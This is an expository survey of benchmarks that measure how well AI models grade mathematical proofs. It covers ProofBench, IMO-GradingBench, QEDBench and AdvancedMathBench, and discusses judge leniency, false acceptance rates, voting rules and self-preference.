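A developer may care less about exact grades than about picking the best of several attempts. To test how well judges can do this, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and human experts graded all 464. For each problem, each judge then selected the proof it had graded highest. The proofs that ProofGrader selected had an average human grade of 4.14 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for another o3-based judge that only called proofs correct or incorrect. Always picking the proof with the highest human grade would have given an average of 4.62.

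The ideal selector scores 4.62 − 2.48 = 2.14 points higher than the right-or-wrong judge. ProofGrader scores 4.14 − 2.48 = 1.66 points higher, which is 78% of that difference. The right-or-wrong judge does badly partly because it cannot rank proofs that get the same verdict. If it accepts six of the 16, its verdicts don't distinguish a complete proof from one with a gap among those six.

The right-or-wrong judge is also a weak baseline. In ProofBench, o3's single attempts at the 29 problems from 2025 averaged about 2.8 points. Those were different attempts with partly different graders, but the comparison suggests that the judge did no better than picking a proof at random. ProofGrader came within half a point of the ideal selector's 4.62, which is a firmer comparison. ProofGrader also beat two methods in which o3 compared proofs in pairs, one using a knockout tournament and the other using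 every possible pair.

### ProofAutoGrader and IMO-GradingBench

Google DeepMind developed a similar judge while preparing its Gemini models for the 2025 IMO. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced, that is separate from ProofBench. The judge, ProofAutoGrader, is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with the problem, a reference solution, grading guidelines for that problem and the solution to be marked. It can give only four grades: 7 for a correct solution, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for anything less.

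The researchers compared its grades with those of human experts for 14 publicly available AI systems. The correlation between the systems' average scores from the two sets of grades was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). For 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

These figures show that ProofAutoGrader can rank systems well, but they are weak evidence that any single grade is accurate. Each average covers 30 problems, so a grade that is too high on one problem can offset one that is too low on another. Correlation also doesn't detect uniformly generous grading, because it stays the same if every system's average rises by a point.

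Individual grades could be badly wrong. In one solution, a model concluded that B ≥ C because A ≥ B and A ≥ C, which does not follow. The human grader gave the solution 0 points, but ProofAutoGrader marked the step as valid. *Hyperagents* (2026), which compares ProofAutoGrader with an automatically discovered alternative, reports that ProofAutoGrader often labels almost correct solutions as fully correct.

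Luong and colleagues therefore used human grades for all their main results on proofs and recommended ProofAutoGrader to supplement human checking. But expert grading is slow and expensive, and other researchers have relied more heavily on the automatic grades. For example, most of the scores in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) come from the automatic grader, while humans graded one full run from each of two Gemini models.

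IMO-GradingBench uses the human grades from DeepMind's project to test models as judges. It contains 1,000 solutions to the 30 advanced problems, each with an expert's grade. The judge sees only the problem and the solution, and sorts the solution into one of four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The categories are roughly equal in size, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The best of the five models in the original test, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%. The low scores reflect both the lack of a reference or guidelines and the fact that errors on single solutions no longer cancel out.

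### Cheap judges and voting rules

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Benjamin Grayzel later used IMO-GradingBench with its reference solutions to test whether a judge given a reference solution still needs to be an expensive model. He compared three cheap open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B) with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He gave all five the reference solution and a general guide to the grades 0, 1, 6 and 7, but not the problem's marking scheme. A proof passed if it received at least 6 points.

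On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, DeepSeek 86.0%, Claude 85.5%, Gemini 84.0% and Gemma 79.5%. GPT-OSS-120B's figure is the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%. A majority vote of the three cheap models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek and Gemma, matched Claude. Grading the 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude. The vote cost $1.73, about a quarter of what Gemini cost at its default setting. The sample is too small to rank the leading judges, but GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek were not measurably worse than the expensive models.

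Grayzel then ran only the cheap models on all 1,000 proofs, of which the experts had passed 341, and compared ways of combining their verdicts:

| Judge or rule | Accepted proofs that experts passed (precision) | Expert-passed proofs accepted (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.6% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0% | 95.3% |
| Majority of the three | 74.4% | 91.2% |
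| Unanimity of the three | 85.5% | 77.7% |

The unanimity rule had the highest precision, 0.855. It accepted 310 proofs, of which the experts had failed 45, or about one in seven. The experts had given 32 of those 45 a grade of 4 or 5, but the judges could choose only between 1 and 6. Accepting such a proof may be a small error when marking a student's work, but a mathematician who builds on the proof needs the missing part to be true.

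Majority voting had the highest recall of the voting rules, 0.912, although Gemma alone accepted more of the proofs that the experts had passed. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority avoided about 62 false acceptances but added about 46 false rejections. Someone who will rely on accepted proofs without further checking may prefer unanimity, but an expert who will read every accepted proof may prefer majority voting because it rejects fewer valid proofs.

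The precision would be lower if valid proofs were rarer. The unanimity rule accepted 6.8% of the proofs that the experts had marked as failing. If only 100 of 1,000 proofs were valid and the error rates stayed the same, the rule would accept about 78 valid proofs and 61 invalid ones, a precision of about 56%.

Some of the 45 proofs may have deserved to pass. Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, grade 25 of them without seeing the earlier verdicts. It agreed with the experts on 15 and with the cheap judges on 10. Its decisions often depended on a single point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

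When he repeated the experiment on ProofBench, Gemma went from the worst of the three single judges on IMO-GradingBench to the best, and DeepSeek went from best to worst. Unanimity again had higher precision than majority voting (0.887 against 0.786) and lower recall (0.585 against 0.819). The effect of the voting rule therefore seems more dependable than the ranking of the single judges.

### Correct proofs that take another route

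A judge given a reference solution might mistake a different argument for a wrong one. Luong and colleagues give a geometry example in which a model found a solution unlike anything in the reference or the guidelines. Its key lemma was false as stated because it omitted a condition, but the condition was easy to supply. The human grader gave the solution 6 points and ProofAutoGrader gave it 0. Because of the error in the lemma, the case doesn't show how ProofAutoGrader would have graded a flawless proof by the same route.

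Marking schemes can cause the same problem. The experts who reviewed ProofBench's schemes noticed that the schemes usually assigned points to steps of the official solution. For one competition problem outside ProofBench, the official scheme based partial credit on how strong a bound the contestant proved, by any method, whereas the model's scheme gave credit for steps of the official proof.

The averages in ProofBench show no general penalty. All six judges gave higher grades when a reference was added to the scheme, and o3 gave good proofs (those the experts had graded 5 to 7) 0.8 points more with both the reference and the scheme than with neither. But most of these proofs may have followed a familiar route, and if so, the averages could hide harsh grading of the few that did not. None of these studies compares how often a judge accepts correct proofs that resemble the reference with how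 often it accepts correct proofs that don't, so the size of any penalty is unknown.

One remedy is to collect several reference solutions. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro group the known solutions to each problem by approach, find the group closest to the proof, and grade the proof against it. On 90 solutions to problems proposed for the IMO, this raised the quadratic weighted kappa (the chance-corrected agreement with human grades) from 0.43 to 0.55. Having the model also write a marking scheme from the matching solution raised it to 0.70. On a second set of solutions, from the 2025 IMO and USAMO, kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.42, and then to 0.67 with the marking scheme. The experiment didn't include a judge with an arbitrarily chosen reference, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from matching the approach. The method also can't help with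 a correct proof that takes a new approach.

### Problems without a known solution

An open problem has no reference solution, and so no marking scheme based on one. Better guides to how models would judge such problems are therefore the results for judges with neither aid, and tests like Trojan-Bench, in which judges without a reference look for errors planted in correct proofs. In ProofBench, removing both aids raised o3's error from 0.96 to 1.68 points. o3 was especially unreliable on problems it could not solve itself. When its own attempt had earned at most 2 points, it graded solutions an average of 1.4 points too high without the aids.

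Cheap judges may also lose their advantage without a reference solution. Naik and colleagues gave their judges no reference solutions and found that small models trailed the leading ones. Two of their three collections were IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench. Grayzel suggests that a reference leaves the judge less to work out for itself. The two studies fit that explanation but don't establish it, because they used different models, prompts and thresholds for a correct proof.

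## University proofs and lenient judges: QEDBench

Olympiad problems require only elementary mathematics, so a judge that does well on them may still do badly on a proof about integrals or abstract algebra. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues tested judges on university mathematics with QEDBench, which they released in February 2026 and presented at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The benchmark contains 272 problems from ten fields, at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level.

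QEDBench takes its problems from textbooks and doctoral qualifying exams, reworded so that models could not simply recall a solution. Five models each attempted every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research. Forty-eight experts, all with at least PhD-level coursework, spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts worked on each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

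### The scale and the two rubrics

The experts gave each proof a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and a proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. A score of 0.9 meant an oversight, such as a small missing case or a step with too little explanation. A score of 0.75 meant an actual error, even if it was isolated and easy to fix.

One problem shows how hard this distinction can be to draw. It concerns a graph, a set of n points (vertices) with edges joining some pairs of them. In this graph, any n/2 vertices have at least n/2 + αn neighbours between them, where α is a positive constant. Given a sequence of sets that each contain at least (1 − α)n vertices, the task is to prove that a route along the edges can visit one vertex from each set in turn. The proof works by counting the vertices that such a route can reach in each set. If it can reach n/2 vertices of one set, these have at least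 n/2 + αn neighbours. The next set leaves out at most αn vertices, so it contains at least n/2 of those neighbours, and the argument repeats.

The assumption covers only sets of exactly n/2 vertices, so if the route can reach more, the author should first choose n/2 of them. A proof that skips this step scores 0.9 and passes if the author clearly has it in mind, but scores 0.75 and fails if the author seems to believe that the assumption covers larger sets.

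Each problem had two marking schemes, or rubrics. The expert rubric allows standard graduate-level theorems and lets authors omit steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric limits authors to material from a particular course and penalises advanced theorems used without derivation. For the graph problem, it rules out spectral graph theory, which studies graphs through the eigenvalues of matrices. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts revised them. The judges graded every proof with both rubrics, but the experts used only the expert rubric.

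### How lenient the judges were

The seven judges were GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and gave an average score of 0.795. Using the same rubric, Llama passed 90.2% and averaged 0.901. Qwen averaged 0.878, Gemini 0.855 and GPT-5.2 Pro 0.830. Each judge scored between 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 43% (Llama) of the proofs higher than the experts did.

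DeepSeek-V3's pass rate, 72.2%, was the closest to the experts', but largely because its mistakes cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. On 1,360 proofs, that is about 174 false acceptances and 113 false rejections. GPT-5.2 Pro passed slightly more proofs (74.1%) but had a lower false acceptance rate (38.0%), and its scores followed the experts' more closely than any other judge's did.

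The error rates with the course-specific rubric give a fuller comparison. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.6% | 34.4% | 11.0% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.9% | 35.1% | 16.1% | 73% |
| Grok 4 | 80.6% | 39.4% | 10.1% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.7% | 41.1% | 7.7% | 72% |
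| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 41.5% | 7.9% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 76.9% | 59.5% | 6.3% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.9% | 72.1% | 3.4% | 43% |

Llama agreed with the experts on three proofs in four, but its approval was weak evidence that the experts had passed a proof. With the expert rubric, it passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed. The experts passed 68% of all the proofs, about 73% of those Llama passed, and about 83% of those GPT-5.2 Pro passed.

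Some of these false acceptances reflect strict grading by the experts, not errors the judge missed. One problem asks for a proof that polynomials with integer coefficients and polynomials with real coefficients form rings with different structures. The usual proof notes that the first ring is countable and the second is not. An expert called one model's solution "basically correct" but gave all five solutions 0.75, complaining among other things that only one cited a source for the uncountability of the real numbers. All five count as failed, so a judge that passed them made five false acceptances. Experts could also be generous, and one gave 0.75 to a geometric construction while commenting that "the solution is wrong". Without a second round of grading, we can't tell how much of GPT-5.2 Pro's 38% comes from strict grading, but strict grading can hardly explain why Llama's rate was twice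 as high on the same proofs.

### Differences between fields

The judges' leniency varied by field. In combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite collections, Llama's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen's was 0.30 above. These were the largest gaps in any field, and much larger than Llama's overall gap of 0.106. DeepSeek-V3's largest gap was 0.20, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.18. In complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts did, and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. Grok and Gemini were also slightly stricter than the experts on algorithms. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores were close to the experts' in more fields than any other judge's.

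Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges in combinatorics reward arguments that look rigorous, while in complex analysis they demand routine steps that experts are willing to omit. Differences in proof quality offer a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. The models wrote poor proofs in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pass rate of 27.3% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had one of 9.1%, and nearly perfect proofs in complex analysis. A judge that gave every proof 0.9 without reading it would therefore look lenient in combinatorics and much less lenient, or even harsh, in complex analysis. Comparing judges on proofs that experts had scored equally would separate the two explanations.

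Some fields also have few problems. The pass rates in combinatorics are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the benchmark has only 11 or 22 problems in that field.

### A false claim about spanning trees

Some of the problems asked for proofs of false statements, and Gonzalez and colleagues use two of them to show how judges go wrong. The judges' explanations in these examples may not reflect what produced their scores, because each judge returned only a score in the main experiment and justified it afterwards in response to a second prompt. In one case, GPT-5.2 Pro's explanation for a score of 0.9 ended by recommending 0.75.

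The first problem concerns connected graphs whose edges have weights, such as costs. A spanning tree is a set of edges that links all the vertices without forming a loop, and a minimum spanning tree is one with the lowest total weight. The problem asked for a proof that a graph has only one minimum spanning tree if and only if it has both of these properties:

1. However one divides the vertices into two groups, there is a single lightest edge between the groups.
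2. Every loop has a single heaviest edge.

Property 1 is enough to prove the "if" direction. Removing an edge from a minimum spanning tree splits the vertices into two groups. No edge between the groups can be lighter than the removed one, since swapping it in would lower the total weight. By property 1, the removed edge is the only lightest edge between the groups, so every minimum spanning tree must contain it. This holds for each edge of the tree, so the tree is unique.

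The "only if" direction is false. A counterexample is the path A–B–C, where both edges have weight 1. The graph has only one spanning tree, so its minimum spanning tree is unique. But if one group contains B and the other contains A and C, the two edges between them tie for lightest, so property 1 fails.

GPT-5 Pro gave a valid counterexample to the statement. It then offered a proof of a replacement theorem, that property 2 alone is equivalent to having a unique minimum spanning tree, which is also false. One counterexample is a graph with a central vertex joined to three others by edges of weight 1, and those three joined to each other by edges of weight 2. The three edges from the centre form the only minimum spanning tree, but the three edges of the outer triangle tie for heaviest. The expert gave the solution 0.25, crediting it for identifying the original statement as false but pointing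 out that the replacement was wrong.

GPT-5.2 Pro gave the same solution 0.75. It called the false replacement "the standard characterization" and deducted points partly because the solution did not prove the statement as set. DeepSeek-V3 also gave 0.75 to a solution that made the same false claim. It accepted the counterexample and the claim, but objected that the solution "fails to address the problem as stated, instead refuting it."

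Gonzalez and colleagues present this as judges penalizing a solution for giving a correct refutation. The explanations support that reading, and a solution should not lose points for that. But GPT-5.2 Pro, which deducted points partly for this reason, still scored GPT-5 Pro's solution far higher than the expert did because it overlooked the false theorem.

Claude Opus 4.5 made a different mistake with a solution that used the row of three vertices as its counterexample. It called the counterexample flawed because the two edges tie for lightest "yet the MST [minimum spanning tree] is still unique", although a counterexample to the "only if" direction has to show just that.

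Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to prove the false statement, and the expert gave it 0. GPT-5.2 Pro graded the attempt twice, giving it 0.5 the first time and 0.75 the second. The second time, it called the proof that a unique tree implies property 1 "essentially correct", although it had accepted a counterexample to the same implication in GPT-5 Pro's solution. Its judgment of the implication seems to have depended on which solution it was grading.

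### A false claim in algebra

The second problem, as the judges' explanations restate it, asked for a proof that the quotient of K[x, y] by a polynomial p is an integral domain exactly when p is irreducible. Here K[x, y] is the set of polynomials in x and y with coefficients in a field K, such as the rational numbers. The quotient by p is the system in which p and all its multiples count as zero. It is an integral domain if it has more than one element and two nonzero elements never multiply to zero. If p = xy, for example, the quotient is not an integral domain, because x and y are nonzero in it but their product is zero. A polynomial is irreducible if it is not constant and is not a product of two nonconstant polynomials.

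In this form, the claim fails only when p = 0. The quotient is then K[x, y] itself, which is an integral domain, but 0 is not irreducible. The experts faulted the solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and o3-deep-research for missing the error in the statement, and the solutions scored 0 and 0.25. Most of the judges gave such solutions 0.9.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof also falsely asserted that K[x, y] is a principal ideal domain, meaning that every ideal (a set of polynomials closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial) consists of the multiples of one polynomial. The polynomials with no constant term are a counterexample. They form an ideal that contains x and y, so a single generator would have to divide both. Only nonzero constants do, and the ideal contains none. Six of the judges explained their scores for this solution, and none mentioned this false assertion. GPT-5.2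 Pro called the argument "mathematically sound".

The judges' explanations suggest that they were not as blind to the falsehood of the statement as Gonzalez and colleagues say. Several judges noticed that the solutions had not dealt with the case where p is zero or constant, and treated this as a minor gap. The experts' own general scale gives 0.9 to a proof that omits a small edge case. The invented fact is also easy to repair, because the proof only needs polynomials to factor uniquely into irreducible ones, which they do in K[x, y]. The judges did miss a false sentence, but much of the difference between 0 and 0.9 comes from a disagreement over how much one exceptional case matters.

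Experts did not always reward solutions for challenging a faulty problem, either. On another algebra problem, three solutions scored 0 with the sole comment "Problem with the problem statement", and a fourth scored 0 because it "states the claim is false". Such problems raise the measured false acceptance rates, because a judge that passes a reasonable answer to one disagrees with the experts.

Formal proofs would have exposed the error in the claim about spanning trees, since Lean does not accept proofs of false statements. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, makes a broader objection to QEDBench, arguing that if a proof can be formalised, Lean can check it, and the only thing left to judge is whether the formal theorem is the one its author meant. Gonzalez and colleagues had considered Lean but decided against it because models often failed to write Lean proofs at this level,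 and could also prove a formal statement that was weaker than the intended one or different from it, which an expert would then have to notice. The first problem shrinks as models improve, but the second, checking that the formal statement matches the intended one, is the task Miranda wants benchmarks to measure. In the algebra problem, for instance, someone would have to decide whether the formal statement should allow p = 0.

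### Polish, compliance and advanced theorems

To test whether a polished appearance sways judges, QEDBench measured how densely each proof used LaTeX, the code in which mathematicians typeset formulas. Denser proofs got higher scores from Qwen (a correlation of 0.17) and Llama (0.16), but not from GPT-5.2 Pro. The denser proofs were probably not just better, since GPT-5.2 Pro, whose scores were closest to the experts', did not favour them. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores, so formatting can explain only a little of Qwen's and Llama's leniency.

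The only evidence that the judges tend to side with the problem as stated is a set of examples. Measuring this tendency would require true and false versions of the same problems, with comparable solutions to each. The researchers also give examples of credit awarded where there was no proof. When a model failed to produce a proof, the file sometimes contained only the problem and an error message. GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of these files 0.25 or 0.5, while on two such problems the other six judges all gave 0. Scores this low don't affect pass rates, but they raise a judge's average.

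The evidence on advanced theorems is mixed. One problem asked for a result about prime numbers that was meant to be proved without the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both assumed the theorem, and an expert gave them 0.25 and 0.5, remarking that assuming it made the question pointless. To see whether judges enforce such limits, the researchers compared the judges' grades under the two rubrics. Switching to the course-specific rubric reduced the false acceptance rate only from 38.0% to 34.4% for GPT-5.2 Pro and from 74.8% to 72.1% for Llama.

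Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that judges largely ignore such instructions. But the experts never graded with the course-specific rubric, so nobody knows how far the scores should have fallen. If few proofs relied on forbidden theorems, a small change would be correct. Prompts can change a judge's behaviour, as Naik and colleagues found with their strictest prompt. In QEDBench, however, the lenient judges stayed lenient even when asked for a simple pass or fail. In runs that let judges write a critique, the judges often described a serious flaw and passed the proof anyway.

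### Preference for the same family of models

A judge might also favour proofs by models from its own developer. Comparing average scores cannot establish this, because those proofs may be better or the judge may be generous to everyone. The researchers therefore fitted a regression to test whether judges gave higher scores to proofs by their own developer's models than other factors would predict. It accounted for the experts' score for each proof, each judge's general strictness, and the tendency of some proofs to get higher or lower scores from all judges.

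| Family | Effect on score (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.033 |
| Claude | −0.002 |
| GPT | −0.009 |
| DeepSeek | −0.014 |

Gonzalez and colleagues call these effects negligible, and they are far too small to explain Llama's or Qwen's inflated scores. But the Gemini effect is statistically clear and about as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's overall inflation of 0.035. Gemini 3.0 Pro was also the only model that both wrote and judged proofs. The other three families used different models for the two roles, such as Claude Opus 4.5 judging Claude Sonnet 4.5. The regression is therefore good evidence against a general bias toward models from the judge's own developer, but weaker evidence about how models grade their own work. When a jury of models graded the 2026 USAMO, some judges raised the scores of their own solutions.

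## Invalid proofs that models accept: AdvancedMathBench

In the main experiment of QEDBench, judges returned only a score, so a judge could fail an invalid proof without finding the error. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also asked judges for their reasons and compared these with experts' reasons. The benchmark, released in July 2026, has two parts. VerifierBench tests models as judges on 888 model-written proofs. ProverBench tests how well models write proofs, using 245 problems. The problems come from textbooks, a Chinese student contest, undergraduate examinations at Chinese universities and doctoral qualifying examinations at universities such as Stanford and UCLA. The best model at writing proofs was GPT-5.5-xhigh (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set to reason at great length), which proved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral ones.

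Before experts saw the candidate proofs for VerifierBench, a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judged each one several times. Kong and colleagues dropped the proofs on which its verdicts hardly varied and kept plausible ones on which the verdicts varied more. The benchmark therefore consists of proofs that were hard for at least one model to judge, rather than a random sample of what models write.

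### Fatal and recoverable errors

Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof in full. They recorded the first fatal error (one that breaks the whole argument) and any recoverable errors before it (local faults that a small correction would fix). Earlier benchmarks often asked only for the first error, which in a model's proof may be a slip unrelated to why the proof fails.

One of the proofs, written by a language model, is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. It uses slight changes to a curve that keep its area the same. No such change can shorten the shortest curve, so that curve must have the same curvature everywhere and must be a circle. The proof then concludes that the circle is the shortest curve.

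The experts marked the last step as a fatal error. The argument shows that a shortest curve, if one exists, is a circle, but it doesn't show that one exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, because any whole number n above 1 is smaller than n² and so can't be the largest, which leaves only 1. The experts also marked a recoverable error in an earlier step, where the author defined a direction as pointing to one side of the curve and then used a formula that assumes it points to the other.

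A proof counts as valid in VerifierBench only if it has no errors of either kind. The curve proof would still count as invalid if the confused direction were its only error, whereas the graders of the Open Proof Corpus forgave small slips. The false acceptances in VerifierBench can therefore include proofs that are sound apart from a small error. As in ProofBench, the experts could see model-written assessments while they worked, though they were told not to trust them.

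### Verdicts with and without reasons

Each judge saw the problem and the proof, without a reference solution, and returned an assessment, a list of errors and the number of the first faulty step. Kong and colleagues scored these reports in two ways. The simpler score considers only whether the judge was right about the proof being valid or invalid:

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
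|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | about 96% | about 40% | about 57% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, and the rates for Intern-S2 are estimated from its error counts. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never rejected a valid proof, but it accepted 62% of the invalid ones. About half the proofs in the set are valid, so about 61% of the proofs it accepted were valid, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5-xhigh.

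GPT-5.5's mistakes matter beyond this benchmark because other researchers rely on its verdicts. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of automated proving in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if GPT-5.5 passes it in at least two of three readings.

The second score also depends on the judge's reasons. A model called the meta-verifier compares the judge's report with the experts' annotations. Accepting a valid proof earns full credit. For an invalid proof, the credit depends on which errors the judge found. In the example of the curve, a judge earns full credit for pointing out both the missing proof of existence and the confused direction, without adding any serious false objection. Finding only the missing proof of existence, which is the fatal error, earns less. Rejecting the proof only because of the confused direction, or because of a step that is sound, counts as a poor match but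 still earns half credit. Accepting the proof earns no credit.

The meta-verifier is gpt-oss-120b, which is a weak judge of proofs. But its task here is easier, because it is given the experts' findings and only has to compare two descriptions of the errors. Its assessments agreed with those of experts 96.7% of the time.

When the models' reasons were also checked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1, at 65.1, and no model scored above 55.8% on the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh had rejected 73.3% of those proofs, so its rejections earned at most about three-quarters of full credit on average. Checking the reasons lowered balanced F1 by an average of 9.0 points across all models.

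This fall comes from correct rejections whose reasons did not fully match the experts'. In some of these cases the judge was right by luck, and anyone revising the proof from its report would rewrite a sound step and leave the real error in place. In others the judge found the fatal error but missed a minor one, which is a much smaller failing. However, judges also get half credit for poor reasons, which makes them look better than their explanations deserve. The size of the fall therefore doesn't show how many rejections had the wrong reasons, but it does show that counting correct verdicts overstates how well the judges found errors.

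### Which errors the judges missed

Kong and colleagues classified the errors in the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh and Intern-S2 accepted:

| Error in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 | 100 |
| Calculation error | 15 | 32 |
| False mathematical claim | 5 | 14 |
| Circular argument | 3 | 6 |
| Incomplete argument, such as a missing case | 14 | 45 |
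| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| Misread problem or wrong goal | 11 | 34 |
| Unfounded assumption or misapplied theorem | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **112** | **251** |

Kong and colleagues call the errors in the first four rows reasoning errors and those in the next two structural errors. Reasoning errors account for 66% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's false acceptances and structural errors for 22%. They conclude that judges struggle with faults that require considering the argument as a whole.

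Reasoning errors may lead these counts because they are the most common kind in the invalid proofs, rather than because they are harder to catch. Comparing the two judges is more informative, because they read the same proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh missed about half as many leaps and calculation errors as Intern-S2 and about a third as many misread problems, but almost as many wrong references.

In the paper's example of a wrong reference, one step cites step 4 for an equality derived in steps 2 and 3. Few mathematicians would call a proof invalid for such a minor fault, so about a tenth of GPT-5.5-xhigh's false acceptances may reflect the benchmark's strict definition of validity more than poor judgment.

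The leaps, which make up 46% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's false acceptances, are harder to assess because mathematicians themselves disagree about them most. In one example from linear algebra, the proof's author assumes without justification that if a linear map sends a subspace into itself, the subspace splits into parts that each lie in one of the map's eigenspaces (sets of vectors that the map only multiplies by a fixed number). This is true for diagonalisable maps, but proving it can be the main work of an exercise, and a judge who knows the fact may overlook the missing proof. False claims and circular arguments, which mathematicians reject almost unanimously once they see them, account for only eight of the 112 false acceptances.

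GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. In one case, a judge rejected a valid argument about stability because it used a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation. The figure of 94 is less striking given that the only other named category was for judges that misunderstood a convention. Intern-S2 rejected only 17 valid proofs, five of them because it misunderstood a convention.

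The instructions probably contributed to the strictness by telling judges to be conservative about steps that were plausible but poorly justified. The meta-verifier then based its verdict mainly on the judge's list of errors, accepting the proof if the list was empty and rejecting it if the list contained any substantive objection. A thorough judge that considered a proof sound but listed an omission could therefore produce a false rejection. Naik and colleagues suggest another cause for the strictness they saw with a step-by-step prompt. A judge that examines each step separately may miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem.

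GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted leaps that the experts considered errors and rejected omissions that they considered normal, so changing its strictness alone would not fix its errors. To reduce both kinds of mistake, it would have to get better at judging which missing steps matter.

### Writing proofs and judging them

For some puzzles, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a large grid can take an enormous amount of work but checking a completed one is quick. A Sudoku checker has a fixed list of rows, columns and boxes to inspect, whereas a reader of a prose proof must first work out what needs checking.

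Kong and colleagues tested whether models that write better proofs also judge proofs better, using 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both parts of the benchmark. Eleven models wrote proofs for these problems and judged 91 existing proofs. GPT-5.5 counts as two of the eleven because it ran at two levels of effort. The table shows seven of the models, and its last two columns take the judges' reasons into account.

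| Model | Own proofs accepted | Valid proofs accepted | Score on invalid proofs | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 68% | 63% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 61% | 57% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 99% | 41% | 58% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96% | 32% | 49% |

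GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best model at writing proofs, rejected almost half of the valid proofs. Its balanced F1 was lower than that of GLM-5.2, which wrote far fewer acceptable proofs. Kong and colleagues compared the models' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Skill at writing proofs had a correlation of 0.78 with the score on invalid proofs, but only 0.21 with balanced F1. Its correlation with accepting valid proofs was −0.49, so models that were better at writing proofs tended to reject more valid ones.

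Strictness may therefore explain part of the 0.78, but probably not all of it, because a rejection with poor reasons earns only half credit.

Eleven models are very few for estimating a correlation. Even if the two versions of GPT-5.5 are treated as separate models, a rough 95% margin runs from about 0.3 to 0.95 for the correlation with the score on invalid proofs, and from about −0.5 to 0.7 for the correlation with balanced F1. The second correlation also depends heavily on the two weakest models, gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2, which were last at both writing and judging. Without them, it changes from 0.21 to about −0.44, while the first falls only to about 0.60. The link between writing good proofs and catching bad ones is therefore the firmer result. Both correlations also rely on a trained judge, not human experts, to decide which of the models' own proofs were acceptable.

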